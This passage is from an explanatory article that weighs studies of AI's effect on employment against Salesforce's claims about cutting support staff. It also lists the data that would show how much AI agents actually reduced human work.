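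Studies of whole countries have found much less. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, one Danish and one US study found no discernible link between AI and overall employment. For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI, including customer support and software development, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. They reported that chatbots saved users about 3% of their time but had no measurable effect on earnings or hours, and they could rule out average effects larger than 1%.

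Elena Magrini, an economist at the data company Lightcast, similarly told *Human Resources Director* in October 2026 that the labour data did not show AI replacing workers in large numbers.

The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. If young people in the most exposed jobs made up 2% of all employees, a 13% fall in their number would lower total employment by only about 0.3%, which ordinary hiring elsewhere could easily offset. The Danish data also come from 2023 and 2024, when most workers used chatbots for help with single tasks. AI agents that handle a customer's request from start to finish might have larger effects, and Salesforce launched its agent product, Agentforce, only in late 2024.

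On balance, the studies indicate that AI has probably reduced hiring of young people for some exposed jobs, without yet causing a large fall in total employment. A British study cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* also found that highly exposed companies had slowed their hiring, particularly for junior positions.

That pattern resembles what Salesforce says about not replacing support staff and not adding engineers. It looks less like the August layoffs, which included directors and vice presidents. But the findings are averages across many companies, and Salesforce could have cut senior jobs because of AI even if most employers did not.

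### A study of a support team

*Generative AI at Work* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, is closer to Salesforce's case. It covers 5,172 customer support workers at a large business software company. The company gave them an AI assistant that suggested replies during chats. Because it did so in stages, the economists could compare workers who had the tool with those still waiting for it. Workers with the assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. New and less skilled workers gained most, while the most experienced gained little.

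If productivity rose 15% and the number of issues stayed the same, a team of 9,000 could do its work with about 7,800 people. That would explain roughly 1,200 of the 4,000-job reduction in Salesforce's support team. Agentforce's effect could well be larger, because the assistant in the study used a model that predates ChatGPT and a person still handled every conversation, while Salesforce's agents close many conversations on their own.

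The study's design matters more here than its 15% figure. Some workers got the tool later than others, so the economists could estimate what would have happened without it. Salesforce also introduced its help-site agent gradually, starting with a pilot for 200 users, so it may have the records for a similar comparison.

### What would settle the Salesforce case

Salesforce has released some of the necessary data, usually as rounded totals in interviews or on earnings calls. It has not published consistent figures for any team covering the periods before and after it introduced AI agents.

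| Data | What it would help establish | What Salesforce has released |
|---|---|---|
| Support staff each month, with contractors listed separately | Whether the team shrank before or after agents took over conversations | Benioff's totals of 9,000 and about 5,000, without exact dates |
| Layoffs, resignations and transfers in support | How many people lost their jobs against their will | "Hundreds" of transfers; no figures for the rest |
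| Cases reaching support engineers each month | Whether agents removed work or answered questions nobody would have asked a person | About two million requests a year; VentureBeat reported a 5% fall in cases in mid-2025 |
| Staff hours per case and customers' waiting times | Whether the remaining staff had to absorb the work | Customers reach an engineer 22% faster; no hours per case |
| Hires and departures by team | Whether hiring fell most where AI did most of the work | About 15,000 engineers, "mostly flat"; no hires or departures |
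| Staffing plans from before the agents | How many people the company expected to need without AI | None |
| Results for customers who got the agent later | What happened to similar work without AI | None |

The most useful of these for the support team would be the number of cases and the hours spent on each. Multiplying them gives the amount of human work that remained. If that total fell by about 40% before or while the team shrank, Benioff's account would be largely right. If it fell by 10%, either most of the 4,000 jobs must have gone for other reasons, such as the company's margin targets, or the remaining staff must have taken on much more work.

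Comparing groups of customers would make the result more reliable. Suppose one group got the agent a year before another, and staff hours that year fell by 35% for the first group and 10% for the second. The 10% is an estimate of how much hours would have fallen without the agent, because of better help articles or simpler products, so the agent would account for about 25 percentage points of the first group's drop. The 25-point estimate would be too high if Salesforce had started with the customers whose questions were easiest.

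Figures on cases and hours would not help much with the August round, because only some of the 133 jobs were in support. For each of the others, Salesforce would need to disclose whether the work had stopped or had passed to colleagues or software. If the work stopped, as may have happened with the sustainability post, that would suggest a change of priorities. If colleagues took over an engineer's work, AI might still have made that possible, and Salesforce could check by comparing the team's output before and after it adopted coding agents. So far, the public has only the job titles in the state notices.
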